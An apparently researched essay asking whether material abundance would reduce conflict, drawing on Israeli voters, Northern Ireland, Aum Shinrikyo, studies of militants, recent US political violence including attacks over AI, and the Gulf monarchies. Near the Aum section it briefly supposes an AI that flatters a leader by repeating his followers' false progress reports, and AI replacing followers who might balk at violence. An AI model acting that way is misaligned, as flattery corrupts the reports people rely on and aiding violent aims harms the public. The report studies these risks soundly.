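People who don't hold an issue sacred can still decide an election. *Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo, 2019) studied 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters before the 2015 election. The researchers randomly assigned most of them to receive $50 or $100 in Israeli or Palestinian financial assets, or vouchers to buy stocks, and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. This lowered support for right-wing parties sceptical of peace talks by 4 to 5 percentage points, from 36% among voters who received no assets, and raised support for parties that wanted to restart talks by 4 to 6 points, from 25%.

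The effect was at least as strong among voters whose assets the researchers had withdrawn before election day, so voters were not simply protecting their shares. They became more willing to accept specific concessions for peace and saw larger economic benefits in an agreement. The change in voting intentions lasted at least a year. The sample included extra swing voters and was more secular than the Jewish population as a whole, so the results are weak evidence about absolutists. But these voters worked out for themselves what the conflict was costing by watching the market, without anyone offering them money for concessions.

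Northern Ireland is a harder test, because a settlement there had to satisfy armed groups as well as voters. Its mostly Catholic nationalists wanted to join the Republic of Ireland, and its mostly Protestant unionists wanted to stay in the United Kingdom. The conflict killed about 3,500 people before the Good Friday Agreement of 1998 largely ended it.

Unemployment had fallen by more than half since the mid-1980s. Foreign donors had also paid for jobs and community projects on both sides, through the International Fund for Ireland from 1986 and a European Union peace programme from 1995. Better prospects probably made paramilitary life less attractive, as higher coffee wages did in Colombia.

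However, the violence did not closely follow the economy. Nearly 500 people died in 1972, the worst year, but deaths were usually below 100 a year in the mid-1980s, when unemployment was far higher. The main ceasefires came in 1994, before much of the growth, so peace produced some of the prosperity that people credit for the agreement.

The central bargain in 1998 was about recognition. The Republic of Ireland dropped its constitutional claim to Northern Ireland, and Britain agreed to a united Ireland if majorities in both parts of the island voted for one. People in Northern Ireland could call themselves Irish, British or both. Neither community had to renounce its goal, and the aid money had never been a payment for doing so. Six years later, talks on restoring the shared government broke down partly because the unionist leader Ian Paisley wanted photographs of the Irish Republican Army's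 weapons being destroyed, which the IRA considered a humiliation. Prosperity did not settle the questions of recognition. It seems to have made peace easier to keep, but a single case can't show how much.

### What makes an issue sacred

Abundance could still matter if it affected how many issues become sacred. *Religion, group threat and sacred values* (2012), by Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues, reports the 2011 survey of young Palestinians. Those who prayed and went to mosque more often were more likely to hold East Jerusalem and the right of return sacred, especially if they thought their people were in constant danger. The pattern did not hold for recognising Israel, and these are only correlations. Atran also reports experiments in which people who felt socially excluded began to treat merely important values as sacred.

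Abundance should help when poverty is the source of the fear or exclusion, but two surveys in comfortable places suggest that it won't when the source is a hostile army. Atran and his colleagues looked for people who both held democracy sacred and felt completely at one with their country. In Spain in 2014, they made up 12% of a large sample, and only after the researchers had reminded people of terrorism. In Taiwan, which faces a possible Chinese invasion, they made up 49% of 613 reservists, emergency workers and others likely to respond to an attack. The Taiwanese were chosen for their roles, which must explain part of the gap. Even so, about half of them held a value that they would make large sacrifices to defend, despite living well.

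Leaders can also make an issue sacred on purpose. Sheikh and colleagues give the example of Gandhi, who turned salt into a sacred cause in the campaign against British rule. Dehghani and colleagues note that Iran's economics minister compared international sanctions to those the Prophet Muhammad's opponents imposed on his followers. Leaders could still do this under material abundance, and AI that writes persuasive messages could make it easier.

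## Aum Shinrikyo: mass violence by an affluent religious group

Shoko Asahara, the founder of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, persuaded thousands of people in one of the world's richest countries that he alone could save them from the end of the world. On 20 March 1995, some of his closest followers released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and sending about 6,000 to hospital. Most of the men who ran the weapons programme had good degrees, and several had left good jobs to join the sect.

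Much of what outsiders know about these men comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study based partly on interviews with members in prison. The interviews lasted an hour at most, and the prison allowed no recordings. Several of the prisoners were on death row and may have had reason to play down how freely they had acted.

### From a yoga class to a rich sect

Asahara, born Chizuo Matsumoto, grew up poor and nearly blind. He failed to get into university and worked as an acupuncturist before opening a small yoga school in Tokyo in 1984. Its first students included capable young women who felt stuck in clerical jobs. A year later, a magazine photograph that seemed to show him levitating brought in many more students.

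Asahara taught that a materialistic world was heading for catastrophe, and that 30,000 monks and nuns could prevent it. By the end of 1989 he had about 4,000 followers, only 390 of whom had taken vows, and he had begun to preach that only members would survive. He later decided to hasten the catastrophe himself.

Monks and nuns gave the sect everything they owned, and other members paid thousands of dollars to drink a vial of Asahara's blood. In March 1995, the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Sect Uses Pain to Impel Faith* reported that an electrode cap, supposed to help concentration, cost $10,000 to rent and $100,000 to buy. In a 1995 statement reproduced in *The Aum Shinrikyo yoga cult* (2013), US Senate investigators put the sect's assets at more than $1 billion.

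Little of this money reached commune members. They ate meagre meals, and only top officials could have meat or fish. Aum was a rich organisation made up largely of people who had given up comfortable lives, so it is better evidence about what comfort fails to provide than about how people behave while living in plenty.

### From a hidden death to the subway

The violence began after a follower accidentally drowned during a religious exercise in September 1988. Asahara was about to apply for Aum's legal recognition as a religion, which brought tax relief and protection from the state, so he had the body burned in secret. When a friend of the dead man tried to leave the group a few months later, Asahara ordered five followers to kill him. In April 1989 he gave a sermon to justify such killings. He said an enlightened person may kill someone who is piling up bad karma, because this spares the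 victim from hell and leads to a better rebirth.

That November, six members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and their one-year-old son.

Asahara also tried to gain power peacefully. He and 24 followers stood for parliament in February 1990, in a campaign costing about $7 million. He had already decided that defeat would be a sign from the gods to go ahead with destruction. He won 1,783 of roughly 500,000 votes in his district, and the other candidates lost too. The following month he blamed an international conspiracy, and sect members increasingly came to believe that unenlightened people's lives had no value. The sect then began trying to make weapons that could kill many people.

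Asahara's followers had murdered four people before the election, so it can't explain why the sect became violent, though it may explain why he went from killing particular opponents to attacking the public.

The sect first killed people with sarin in 1994 in Matsumoto, where judges were due to rule on a land dispute involving the sect. Members on trial in January 2000 finally admitted that Asahara had planned and ordered the sect's crimes, according to the Cult Education Institute's *Shoko Asahara and Aum*. In 2004 the Tokyo District Court sentenced him to death, finding that he had ordered the subway attack to head off a police raid. If so, he used a weapon tied to his apocalyptic beliefs to protect the sect. Japan executed him and twelve followers in 2018.

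### What the leaders had, and what they wanted

Danzig and colleagues give short biographies of the six men most involved in the weapons programmes.

| Member | Education | Work before joining | What drew him to the sect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hideo Murai | Physics, Osaka University | Research at a steel company | Lost interest in his job; read the sect's books on yoga and supernatural powers |
| Fumihiro Joyu | Master's in telecommunications, Waseda University | Japan's space agency, for one month | Had loved stories of UFOs and psychic powers since his teens |
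| Kiyohide Hayakawa | Graduate study in landscape planning | Construction and design firms | Read one of Asahara's books; later turned down a well-known Tokyo company |
| Seiichi Endo | Graduate research, Kyoto University | None | Not recorded |
| Tomomasa Nakagawa | Medicine, Kyoto | Junior hospital doctor | Wanted to understand strange states of consciousness |
| Masami Tsuchiya | Master's in chemistry, University of Tsukuba | None | Wanted a rational explanation for religious feelings |

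Aum's early members don't seem to have joined because they needed money. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes them as stifled by a lack of purpose and spirituality. *Terror in Japan* says that new religions across Japan offered meaning and community to people whom the prosperity of the 1980s had left isolated.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed ten former Aum members for his 1999 book *Destroying the World to Save It*. He stressed the intense experiences they had through devotion to the guru and their sense of helping to save the world. The Buddhist magazine *Tricycle*, introducing a piece by Lifton, noted that many recruits came from the professional classes and had grown disenchanted with Japan's values during its economic boom.

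The psychologist Arie Kruglanski's more general theory is that people want to matter, and that failure, rejection or humiliation makes this wish urgent. They may then turn to violence if a cause promises that fighting will make them matter and the people around them share the cause. In 2017 Kruglanski, Katarzyna Jasko and Gary LaFree tested this using data on 1,496 Americans who had committed ideologically motivated crimes. Those who had suffered economic or social setbacks were more likely to have used violence, and so were those with radical friends. But the study included only offenders, so it can't show why most people with similar setbacks don't commit such crimes.

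Aum gave its members many ways to gain status, and people who had left careers in a rich society soon began competing for it. Asahara awarded titles for spiritual progress and later set up a shadow government with Murai as minister of science. According to the Los Angeles Times, many members bought the expensive sacred goods to help them in a fierce competition for rank. Some of the men who planned the Sakamoto murder reportedly saw it as a chance to prove their loyalty and rise within the group.

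Kruglanski's theory fits Murai, who was bored by a good job, better than it fits Nakagawa or Tsuchiya, who wanted explanations for experiences that troubled them. If wanting an explanation also qualifies as searching for significance, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the theory.

It also explains why people joined the sect better than it explains why some of them killed. Bleek puts the sect's Japanese membership at about 10,000 in 1995 and says roughly a dozen people in the inner circle personally carried out its crimes, which is about one member in 800.

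### How Asahara controlled the killers

Nakagawa wrote in a memoir that no member, including him, had imagined killing anyone when they joined. Asahara "chose those who deeply trusted him" and gave them the orders, according to the Cult Education Institute's *Ex-Aum cult member on death row calls founder 'criminal' in memoir*.

Trust was not always enough. When the Sakamoto murders left Nakagawa nervous and depressed, Asahara locked him for a month in a cell barely long enough to lie down in and had videos of sermons played day and night. Nakagawa told Danzig and colleagues that he came out mentally stable and that the later violence did not trouble him. Asahara also always sent several people to commit a crime. Toshihiro Ouchi, who was one of the people sent, testified that each man watched the others and assumed somebody else would object if the order was wrong. After their first crime,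 members could not leave without risking prison or being killed like the man who had tried.

The best evidence that isolation kept people in the sect comes from the election, when many monks and nuns left the communes to campaign, saw ordinary life again and returned to it permanently.

Coercion can't explain everything, though. When Tsuchiya's parents locked him in their house to keep him away from the sect, he escaped and took vows. Weeks after the election defeat, about 1,000 people attended a retreat on a remote island, and many became monks or nuns there. Japanese courts held the killers responsible.

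Most likely, people joined in search of meaning, and Asahara's control turned a few of them into murderers. Material abundance would do nothing to stop a leader from using such methods. Its effect on recruitment is harder to predict. If machines took over work, more people might feel useless, but fewer would be stuck in jobs like the ones Murai and the clerical workers wanted to escape.

### Whether militants are usually poor

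Other violent groups recruit educated people. The economists Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková studied 129 fighters who died serving Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement, in *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (2003). About 28% came from poor families, compared with 33% of Lebanese people of similar age, and 47% had at least some secondary education, compared with 38%. In Palestinian opinion polls, support for attacks on Israelis did not fall as education or living standards rose.

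In *Engineers of Jihad*, Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that engineers made up more than four in ten of the Islamist militants whose university subject they could establish, several times the expected share. They think one reason is frustrated ambition, since economies in much of the Middle East stagnated just as large numbers of engineers graduated. In Saudi Arabia, where engineers could find good jobs, they were not over-represented among militants. This suggests that what people expected to have may matter more than what they have. But engineers were also over-represented among militants who grew up in the West, so Gambetta and Hertog think a taste for order and clear answers also plays a part.

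Some studies find that poverty does matter. Jennifer Kavanagh reanalysed the Hezbollah data in 2011 and found that poverty made people more likely to join if they had finished secondary school. Alexander Lee found that Bengali militants under British rule were better off than the average Bengali but poorer than people who took part in peaceful politics. Comparing militants with the whole population can hide this, because many of the poorest people stay out of politics.

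Another problem is that armed groups choose among their volunteers, as Ethan Bueno de Mesquita argued in *The Quality of Terror* (2005). Suppose 900 people with little schooling and 100 graduates volunteer for a group that needs 50 members and prefers graduates. Every member will have a degree, although 90% of the volunteers did not. An economic slump could increase the number of volunteers of both kinds without changing the members' level of education.

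This objection applies strongly to Aum, which deliberately recruited scientists, so the education of its inner circle reflects what Asahara was looking for rather than who was most willing to join. But the objection also implies a limit to what abundance could achieve. Even if abundance left almost no poor volunteers, a group that needs only a dozen skilled people might still find them.

### Fanaticism and the worst atrocities

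The sect had all three traits that define ideological fanaticism in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al.). Members treated Asahara as infallible, divided humanity into the enlightened and the worthless, and accepted murder as a means of salvation. Althaus and colleagues argue that the most dangerous kind of fanaticism requires all three. A Nazi who was open to evidence might change his mind, and hatred without a willingness to use violence might harm nobody.

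They judge that fanaticism of this kind was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, including the Taiping Rebellion in China, the Holocaust, and the killings under Stalin and Mao. They attribute the other two, the First World War and King Leopold's rule of the Congo, mainly to geopolitical competition and greed. The ten account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths in all atrocities that killed more than 100,000 people.

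Althaus and colleagues made these classifications themselves and say that they are not historians. They count the Second World War as three separate atrocities and leave out famines they consider unintended, such as the one that killed about 30 million people under Mao. They point out that adjusting for world population would probably add the Napoleonic Wars to the list and reduce the eight to seven. These choices don't undermine their claim that fanatics were involved in most of the deaths. It is much harder to show that the killing would not have happened without fanaticism, since power struggles were present in essentially every case.

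Some separate statistical support comes from *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Eswaran, 2021), which found that all three were associated with atrocities between 1800 and 2020, and that religion mattered more than ethnicity. In Eswaran's model, however, atrocities start with a desire for territory, and shared identity makes them deadlier. On that view, many ideological killings also have a material motive.

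Many of these atrocities grew out of poverty, war or economic collapse, which is a more serious problem for a forecast about abundance. The Taiping rebels came from a poor and crowded countryside, and the Bolsheviks took power during a ruinous war. The Nazis won less than 3% of the German vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932, after the Depression had put millions out of work. Hardship helped them take power, but the economic recovery that followed did not make them less dangerous. Germany was close to full employment before the mass killing began.

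The three countries that Althaus and colleagues consider clearly under fanatical rule, Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, produce about 0.5% of the world's output. This may be because wealth protects a country from fanatical rule, but fanatical rule can also make a country poor. North and South Korea split only in the 1940s, and the South is now more than 20 times richer.

Althaus and colleagues also surveyed people in six countries about punishment. They asked, for example, whether we should create hell, if it did not exist, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. They counted only respondents who agreed, also chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer, and thought at least 1% of humanity deserved it. Among the 1,084 respondents who passed quality checks, this group made up 11–14% in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China,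 Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

If poverty produced such wishes, Pakistan should have had the highest rate, but Saudi Arabia's was higher. However, only 13% of the Pakistani respondents passed the checks, and none of the online samples was representative. Many people may also have ticked "agree" only to express disapproval of evil. The survey is a reason to doubt that comfort removes the wish to see enemies suffer, but it can't show how many people would act on that wish.

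### What the sect's money could not buy

Aum spent millions of dollars on its weapons, yet its biological programme is not known to have hurt anybody. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau 2001) concludes from this failure that such weapons may be far harder to make than many people claim. The sect had some trained scientists, but Bleek points out that they lacked the practical knowledge gained from doing the relevant work.

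Aum's weapons programmes were also badly run. Asahara's inner circle kept the work to itself, which protected the secret but shut out members who might have had useful skills. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that leaders exaggerated the progress of their projects to please him. *Aum Shinrikyo’s Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* also attributes the programmes' problems to unchecked fantasy and capricious leadership. The police were remarkably slow to pursue the sect, but even occasional investigations frightened its leaders into shelving the programmes several times. They restarted the work each time and eventually made sarin effective enough to kill people.

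AI could supply skill and organisation. The best public test of whether it supplies the skill is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model part of the work of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use leading AI models with some of their safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

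With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the people with AI reached the step than of those without it. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

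Today's models are much stronger than those of mid-2025, so the result is already a poor guide to how much AI can help a beginner. It is an even worse guide to how much AI could help a group like Aum, whose members had scientific training, years to work and enough money to keep trying after repeated failures.

Everyone in the trial worked alone, so it did not test organisation. An AI that reported progress honestly could have corrected the false reports Asahara received, but one that flattered its user would have repeated them. Capable AI could also replace some of the followers a leader like Asahara depends on, who may hesitate, run away or later testify against him.

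## Political violence in the United States, including attacks over AI

The United States is richer per head than Japan was when Aum attacked the Tokyo subway, but it has had a run of political attacks since 2021, mostly by people acting alone. A high average income therefore doesn't seem to be enough to end political violence. The country isn't materially abundant, though, because many Americans still worry about rent and medical bills.

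### Five ways of counting

RSIS's *Western Far-Right Terrorism in 2025 and Beyond* notes that the federal government keeps no central terrorism database. Researchers compile their own and disagree about what to include.

*Politically Motivated Killers* (Nowrasteh, 2026) counts only murders committed by attackers outside government who had political, ideological, religious or social goals. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) counts killings by extremists, including some with no political motive. *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (McCabe, 2025), written with Daniel Byman for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), includes attacks that killed nobody and failed plots.

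The START research consortium at the University of Maryland uses a much broader definition. Its dataset, described in *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States* (Kane, 2026), also includes hate crimes, attacks at schools and workplaces, and mass violence over personal grievances. The Capitol Police count threats and worrying statements about members of Congress, their families and their staff.

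The table's ADL figures for 2021 and 2022 come from JURIST's *All 2022 extremist-related murders committed by ‘right-wing’ individuals, Anti-Defamation League finds* (2023), and the 2024 figure comes from ADL (2025). *Political Violence Overview 2026* (Kleinfeld, 2026) cites the START figure.

| Who counts | What they count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nowrasteh | Politically motivated murders | 3,577 from 1975 to 2025 |
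| ADL | Killings by extremists | 33 in 2021, 25 in 2022, 13 in 2024 |
| McCabe | Terrorist attacks and plots | 750 from 1994 to 4 July 2025 |
| START | Terrorism, hate crimes and other targeted violence | 34.5% more events in January–August 2025 than a year earlier |
| Capitol Police | Threats and worrying statements | 9,474 in 2024, nearly 15,000 in 2025 |

Deaths from political violence are rare in the United States. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing account for 88% of the murders in Nowrasteh's data. The other 430 murders, committed by 186 killers, average about eight a year. An earlier Cato Institute count found 79 political murders from 2020 to 10 September 2025, or 0.07% of all murders in that time.

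One attacker can determine a year's total when the numbers are this small. On New Year's Day 2025, a man drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people, more than the ADL had counted in all of 2024. Annual deaths are therefore a poor measure of how many Americans are turning to violence. Counts of threats vary less, though they depend on what people report. Charts in the Carnegie Endowment's *Political Violence in the U.S.* show non-political homicides falling for several years while political threats and attacks stayed high, so whatever is reducing non-political homicides does not seem to be reducing political violence.

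Murder counts can also miss most of what matters about an attack. They would record hardly any of what happened on 6 January 2021, when supporters of Donald Trump stormed the Capitol and injured about 140 police officers while Congress was meeting to certify his election defeat. In July 2024 a gunman wounded Trump at a rally and killed a man in the crowd. The Secret Service stopped a second would-be assassin that September, and a third attempt followed in 2026.

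Michigan Public's *A report claims left-wing terrorism is rising* (2025) describes how the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a Utah university on 10 September 2025 added to public fears of political violence. The killing also sharpened a dispute over whether the left or the right was more violent. Two weeks later, McCabe reported that left-wing attacks and plots had outnumbered right-wing ones in the first half of 2025, for the first time in more than 30 years, but that left-wing violence had risen from a very low level and remained well below the historic levels of right-wing and jihadist violence. The 2025 comparison rests on few incidents. Just Security's *Correctly Assessing Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* replies that the far left's previous peaks in the CSIS data, in 2020 and 2022, were eight attacks and plots a year, against more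 than 50 from the far right.

### Who attacks, and who approves

Rachel Kleinfeld, who studies political violence at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the categories of left and right are breaking down. Many recent attackers mix ideas from both sides, or are angry about issues that belong to neither, such as AI, corporations or paedophilia. The man who shot Trump in 2024 had also been interested in shooting President Biden. According to Kleinfeld, most people who now commit political violence have mental health problems, although most people with such problems never commit it. She also thinks many attackers want to feel important, as in Kruglanski's theory of the search for significance, and that they resemble school shooters more than the organised militants of the 1960s.

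Kleinfeld's overview summarises other people's data, and its claim about mental illness needs some caution. Lawyers and reporters look much harder for signs of illness in someone who has just attacked a politician than in anyone else. A diagnosis also doesn't explain why the person chose a political target. If she is right, though, abundance would prevent attacks mainly by providing psychiatric care, and only if the people who needed it accepted it.

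Disillusionment with politics, rather than a lack of money, may also explain why some bystanders approve of political violence. Kleinfeld and Bibbins Sedaca (2024), in *How to Prevent Political Violence*, cite a study in which people aged 18 to 34 were more willing than any other age group to justify killing officials they disagreed with. Supporters of third parties were more willing to justify violence than Republicans or Democrats. At least a third of the violent protesters arrested in Portland, Oregon, after the 2016 election had not voted in it. Kleinfeld and Bibbins Sedaca interpret these findings as signs of disillusionment, though young people also tend to have less money and less secure jobs.

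Americans' approval of political violence changed little through the tense 2024 election. UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans’ views on political violence* describes a nationally representative survey of more than 8,000 adults. The share who thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political aims rose from 32.3% in mid-2024 to 35.6% in mid-2025. Willingness to take part did not rise, and willingness to kill fell slightly.

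Approval of violence varied more between political groups than willingness to commit it. In 2025, 52.2% of Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement thought violence was justified for at least one aim, compared with 32.1% of strong Democrats. But 1.5% of the MAGA Republicans and 1.4% of the strong Democrats said they were very or completely willing to kill someone, and this difference was not significant.

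If the 1.5% of adults who said they were ready to kill for a political aim meant it, that would be about four million Americans. There have been about 14 political murders a year since 2020. Some respondents were probably boasting or ticking boxes carelessly, and the rest had no plan. The survey ended before Kirk's death and the first attacks over AI. The published comparison is by party rather than income, so it can't show whether comfortable people approve of violence less.

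### The attacks on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors say that at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It set an outer gate on fire but hurt nobody. Less than an hour later, at OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away, he allegedly hit the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside.

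The police found him with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document whose first part was titled "Your Last Warning". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) describes it as a call to kill the heads of AI companies and their investors, with names and addresses. He admitted trying to kill Altman and invited others to join him. He also emailed a version of the document to his former college.

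The motive in his writings was fear. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) quotes the phrase "our impending extinction" from them. He told Altman to treat his own survival as "a sign from the divine to redeem yourself". None of the published excerpts mentions wages, rent or any other material complaint.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson, and Newsday reported that the defence blamed a mental health crisis. In July his public defender said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The court also heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of trial, although the defence was not seeking that at the time. Even if he was psychotic, he could still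 have taken a fear from public debate and acted on it.

Two days after the fire, someone in a passing car appeared to fire a shot outside Altman's home. The Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO’s home after last attack* (2026) treated this as a second attack on him, but the police statement gave no motive and did not name Altman. Metro Weekly (2026) reported that officers arrested two people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun and later released them without formal charges. Without evidence of a political aim, the shot doesn't belong in a count of political violence.

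AI staff had received threats before. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 after a reported threat to its employees.

### Gunfire and death threats over data centres

Four days before the fire at Altman's home, someone shot 13 rounds into the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre in his district. A note under the doormat read "No Data Centers". Gibson was at home but was not hurt.

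By August, officials in several states were receiving threats whether they voted for or against data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects* reports that police in Marshall, Michigan, warned council members of a credible death threat about ten days after the council banned new data centres for a year. Whether the sender supported or opposed data centres is unknown. In Box Elder County, Utah, a commissioner who had approved a project said that police were stationed outside his house.

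The third place was Salix, Iowa, a town of 300 people. In April it annexed 900 acres of farmland for a site that Google was considering, and the threats began in May. In August the sheriff's office was investigating Facebook posts that called for violence against the whole town government. The council still voted 3–2 against pausing construction, at a meeting where the mayor called police officers into the room. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) found similar tension at public meetings across the country in September.

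Most violent talk about AI online concerns sabotaging data centres rather than hurting people, according to The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group. But local officials are often targets as well. The terrorism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage suggests that as technology executives hire more guards, attackers may turn to councillors, who have no protection and whose home addresses are easy to find. Guarding executives makes them harder to attack but doesn't remove the motive. Attackers could also shift from data centres to the infrastructure that supports them. Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* points out that data centres depend on substations, power lines and water supplies that are harder to guard.

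### Electricity bills, farmland and extinction

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, distinguishes three kinds of grievance: material grievances such as lost jobs, a sense of lost meaning and control, and fear that technology threatens humanity's survival. *Beyond Misuse*, a 2026 article in a counterterrorism journal, applies this scheme to AI. People can hold all three grievances at once, but abundance would affect each differently.

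Conflicts over electricity bills are the easiest for abundance to resolve. People who fear that a data centre will make their power or water more expensive should have little to fight about if energy becomes nearly free. But companies have to build the data centres first, so bills could rise for years before any abundance arrives.

A secure income would also ease fears about jobs if people trusted it to last. The Soufan Center (2025) argues that beliefs about AI's effect on employment could drive more violence than the actual effect, and it found online calls to destroy data centres before the centres destroy people's livelihoods.

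Material abundance does less to settle conflicts over land, because the supply of land is fixed. A company can pay the farmers around Salix, but someone who wanted to keep living beside open fields still loses them. Some residents may also object mainly to having no say. Cheap goods don't address that objection, and officials who cut off public comment at meetings probably strengthen it.

Fear that AI will cause human extinction would persist under abundance, because free housing would not reassure someone who expects AI to kill everyone. The fear might even grow, since the machines people feared would be the ones making goods cheap. This fear is not a sign of extremism, and many people who share it campaign peacefully. *Beyond Misuse* warns that treating opposition to AI as a security threat could make violence more likely.

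The article also suggests why AI might provoke violence even over modest harms. When software denies someone a benefit or makes their job redundant, they may find that no single person made the decision. They may then direct their anger at whoever is visible, such as a chief executive or the councillor who approved the building. This is plausible, but the article is theoretical and does not test it.

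Most of the threats seem to come from local disputes with a large material element, while the most serious attack on a person came from a fear that money wouldn't relieve. With so few cases, this difference could be due to chance. Even with the Indianapolis note, we can't tell whether the shooter cared about bills, noise or the future of humanity.

In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, published by CSIS in October, McCabe (2026) considers whether these grievances will grow into a lasting terrorist cause, looking at the record of anti-AI violence and how earlier terrorist causes emerged. The historical precedents are very different from one another. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines from 1811, had a material grievance and the support of their neighbours. Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who wanted to bring down industrial society, worked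 alone and killed three people with home-made bombs over 17 years.

The American attacks over AI don't yet resemble either. No organisation has claimed them, and no attacker is known to have kept up a campaign. Lubrano (2026), however, argues in *War Against Technology* that separate acts of sabotage in Europe and North America are converging into a new driver of terrorism. His examples include an anarchist cell's arson attack on a construction site in November 2025. That attack is evidence of organised anti-technology violence, but anarchists were burning property long before AI became one of their targets.

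### Are welfare states any safer?

The United States may be too unequal and insecure to be a good test, since losing a job there can mean losing health insurance. If insecurity is the main cause of political violence, countries with stronger welfare states should have less of it, because they come closer to meeting everyone's needs.

Germany's record is discouraging, with more than 10,000 attacks on politicians in five years, according to Kleinfeld and Bibbins Sedaca. The figure includes insults, threats and vandalism, so it is more comparable to the American count of threats than to the count of murders. Some supporters of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) have assaulted other parties' politicians, but the AfD's own politicians have suffered more violent attacks than any other party's. In 2019 a neo-Nazi shot and killed Walter Lübcke, a regional politician who had defended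 taking in refugees, and in 2020 a gunman in Hanau killed nine people in a racist attack.

France, which also has generous benefits, recorded twelve times as much violence against elected officials in 2023 as in 2022. Attackers assaulted 51 candidates in the weeks before the 2024 parliamentary election.

Norway is even harder to reconcile with the objection, because it is richer per head than the United States and much more equal. In July 2011 a far-right extremist killed 77 people there, most of them at a youth camp run by the Labour Party. Norway had about five million people, so he killed roughly 15 in every million. All the murders in Nowrasteh's American data, including those of 11 September, total about 13 per million over 51 years. One man's attack can't establish a national rate, and Norway has had few others, but it shows that a rich and equal country isn't immune. In Sweden, a man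 stabbed the foreign minister, Anna Lindh, to death in 2003, and another killed a senior psychiatrist at a political festival in 2022.

All four European countries have far fewer ordinary murders per head than the United States. Welfare and equality may therefore protect people from everyday violence better than from political violence, although stricter gun laws must explain some of the gap.

The timing of the increase in American political violence doesn't fit poverty as the cause either. Kleinfeld and Bibbins Sedaca date the sharp rise to 2016, when average incomes were growing. Hostility between the parties had already been rising for decades, so they don't think polarisation alone was enough to cause it. They argue that violence increases when political leaders exploit that hostility and excuse attacks by their own side.

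### What courts, elections and police can do

Institutions may explain more of the difference in political violence between rich countries than income does. In American elections, a small shift in votes can move a party from complete control to none, so each side has a lot to lose. Proportional voting gives the losers some seats, and it lets other parties form a coalition without the extremists. Germany's voting system has not prevented attacks, though, and Kleinfeld and Bibbins Sedaca claim only that it dampens them.

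Their evidence on policing is more direct. Italy and West Germany both faced domestic terrorism in the 1960s and 1970s, but it was worse and lasted longer in Italy, where police used more force. American militias grew in the 1990s after deadly federal sieges at Ruby Ridge and Waco, then declined when the government began arresting their members with less violence. After the Capitol attack, prosecutions scared some users of extremist websites into toning down their language. Each comparison covers only one or two countries, and policing was not the only difference between the cases, but all of them suggest that predictable punishment works better than leniency or brutality.

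Wealthy governments can more easily afford good courts and police, but they can still lose the public's trust. Kleinfeld and Bibbins Sedaca cite a study of Israel, Germany and the United States in which domestic terrorists were more likely to use violence when they thought the government shared their ideology. In January 2025 Trump granted clemency to nearly everyone charged over the Capitol attack, which may have weakened the prosecutions' deterrent effect.

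Deaths may also be rare because most attackers have little skill. The bottle thrown at Altman's home burned a gate, and the 13 bullets fired into Gibson's house missed everyone inside. AI could make such attackers more dangerous. *Beyond Misuse* lists several recent cases in which suspects allegedly used chatbots, including the May 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, where investigators said the suspect had used an AI program to help research explosives. It isn't clear that the suspects learned anything from AI that they couldn't have found with a search engine. But if lone attackers became even slightly more competent, they could kill more people.

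## The Gulf monarchies: rivalry and rule in states that need little labour

A government can do far more damage than a lone attacker, so it matters whether rivalry between states fades once their people are provided for. The closest existing cases are the oil monarchies of the Persian Gulf. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Kuwait and Saudi Arabia do not tax wages. They use money from oil and gas exports to give their citizens free schooling and health care, cheap fuel, help with housing and, very often, a government job.

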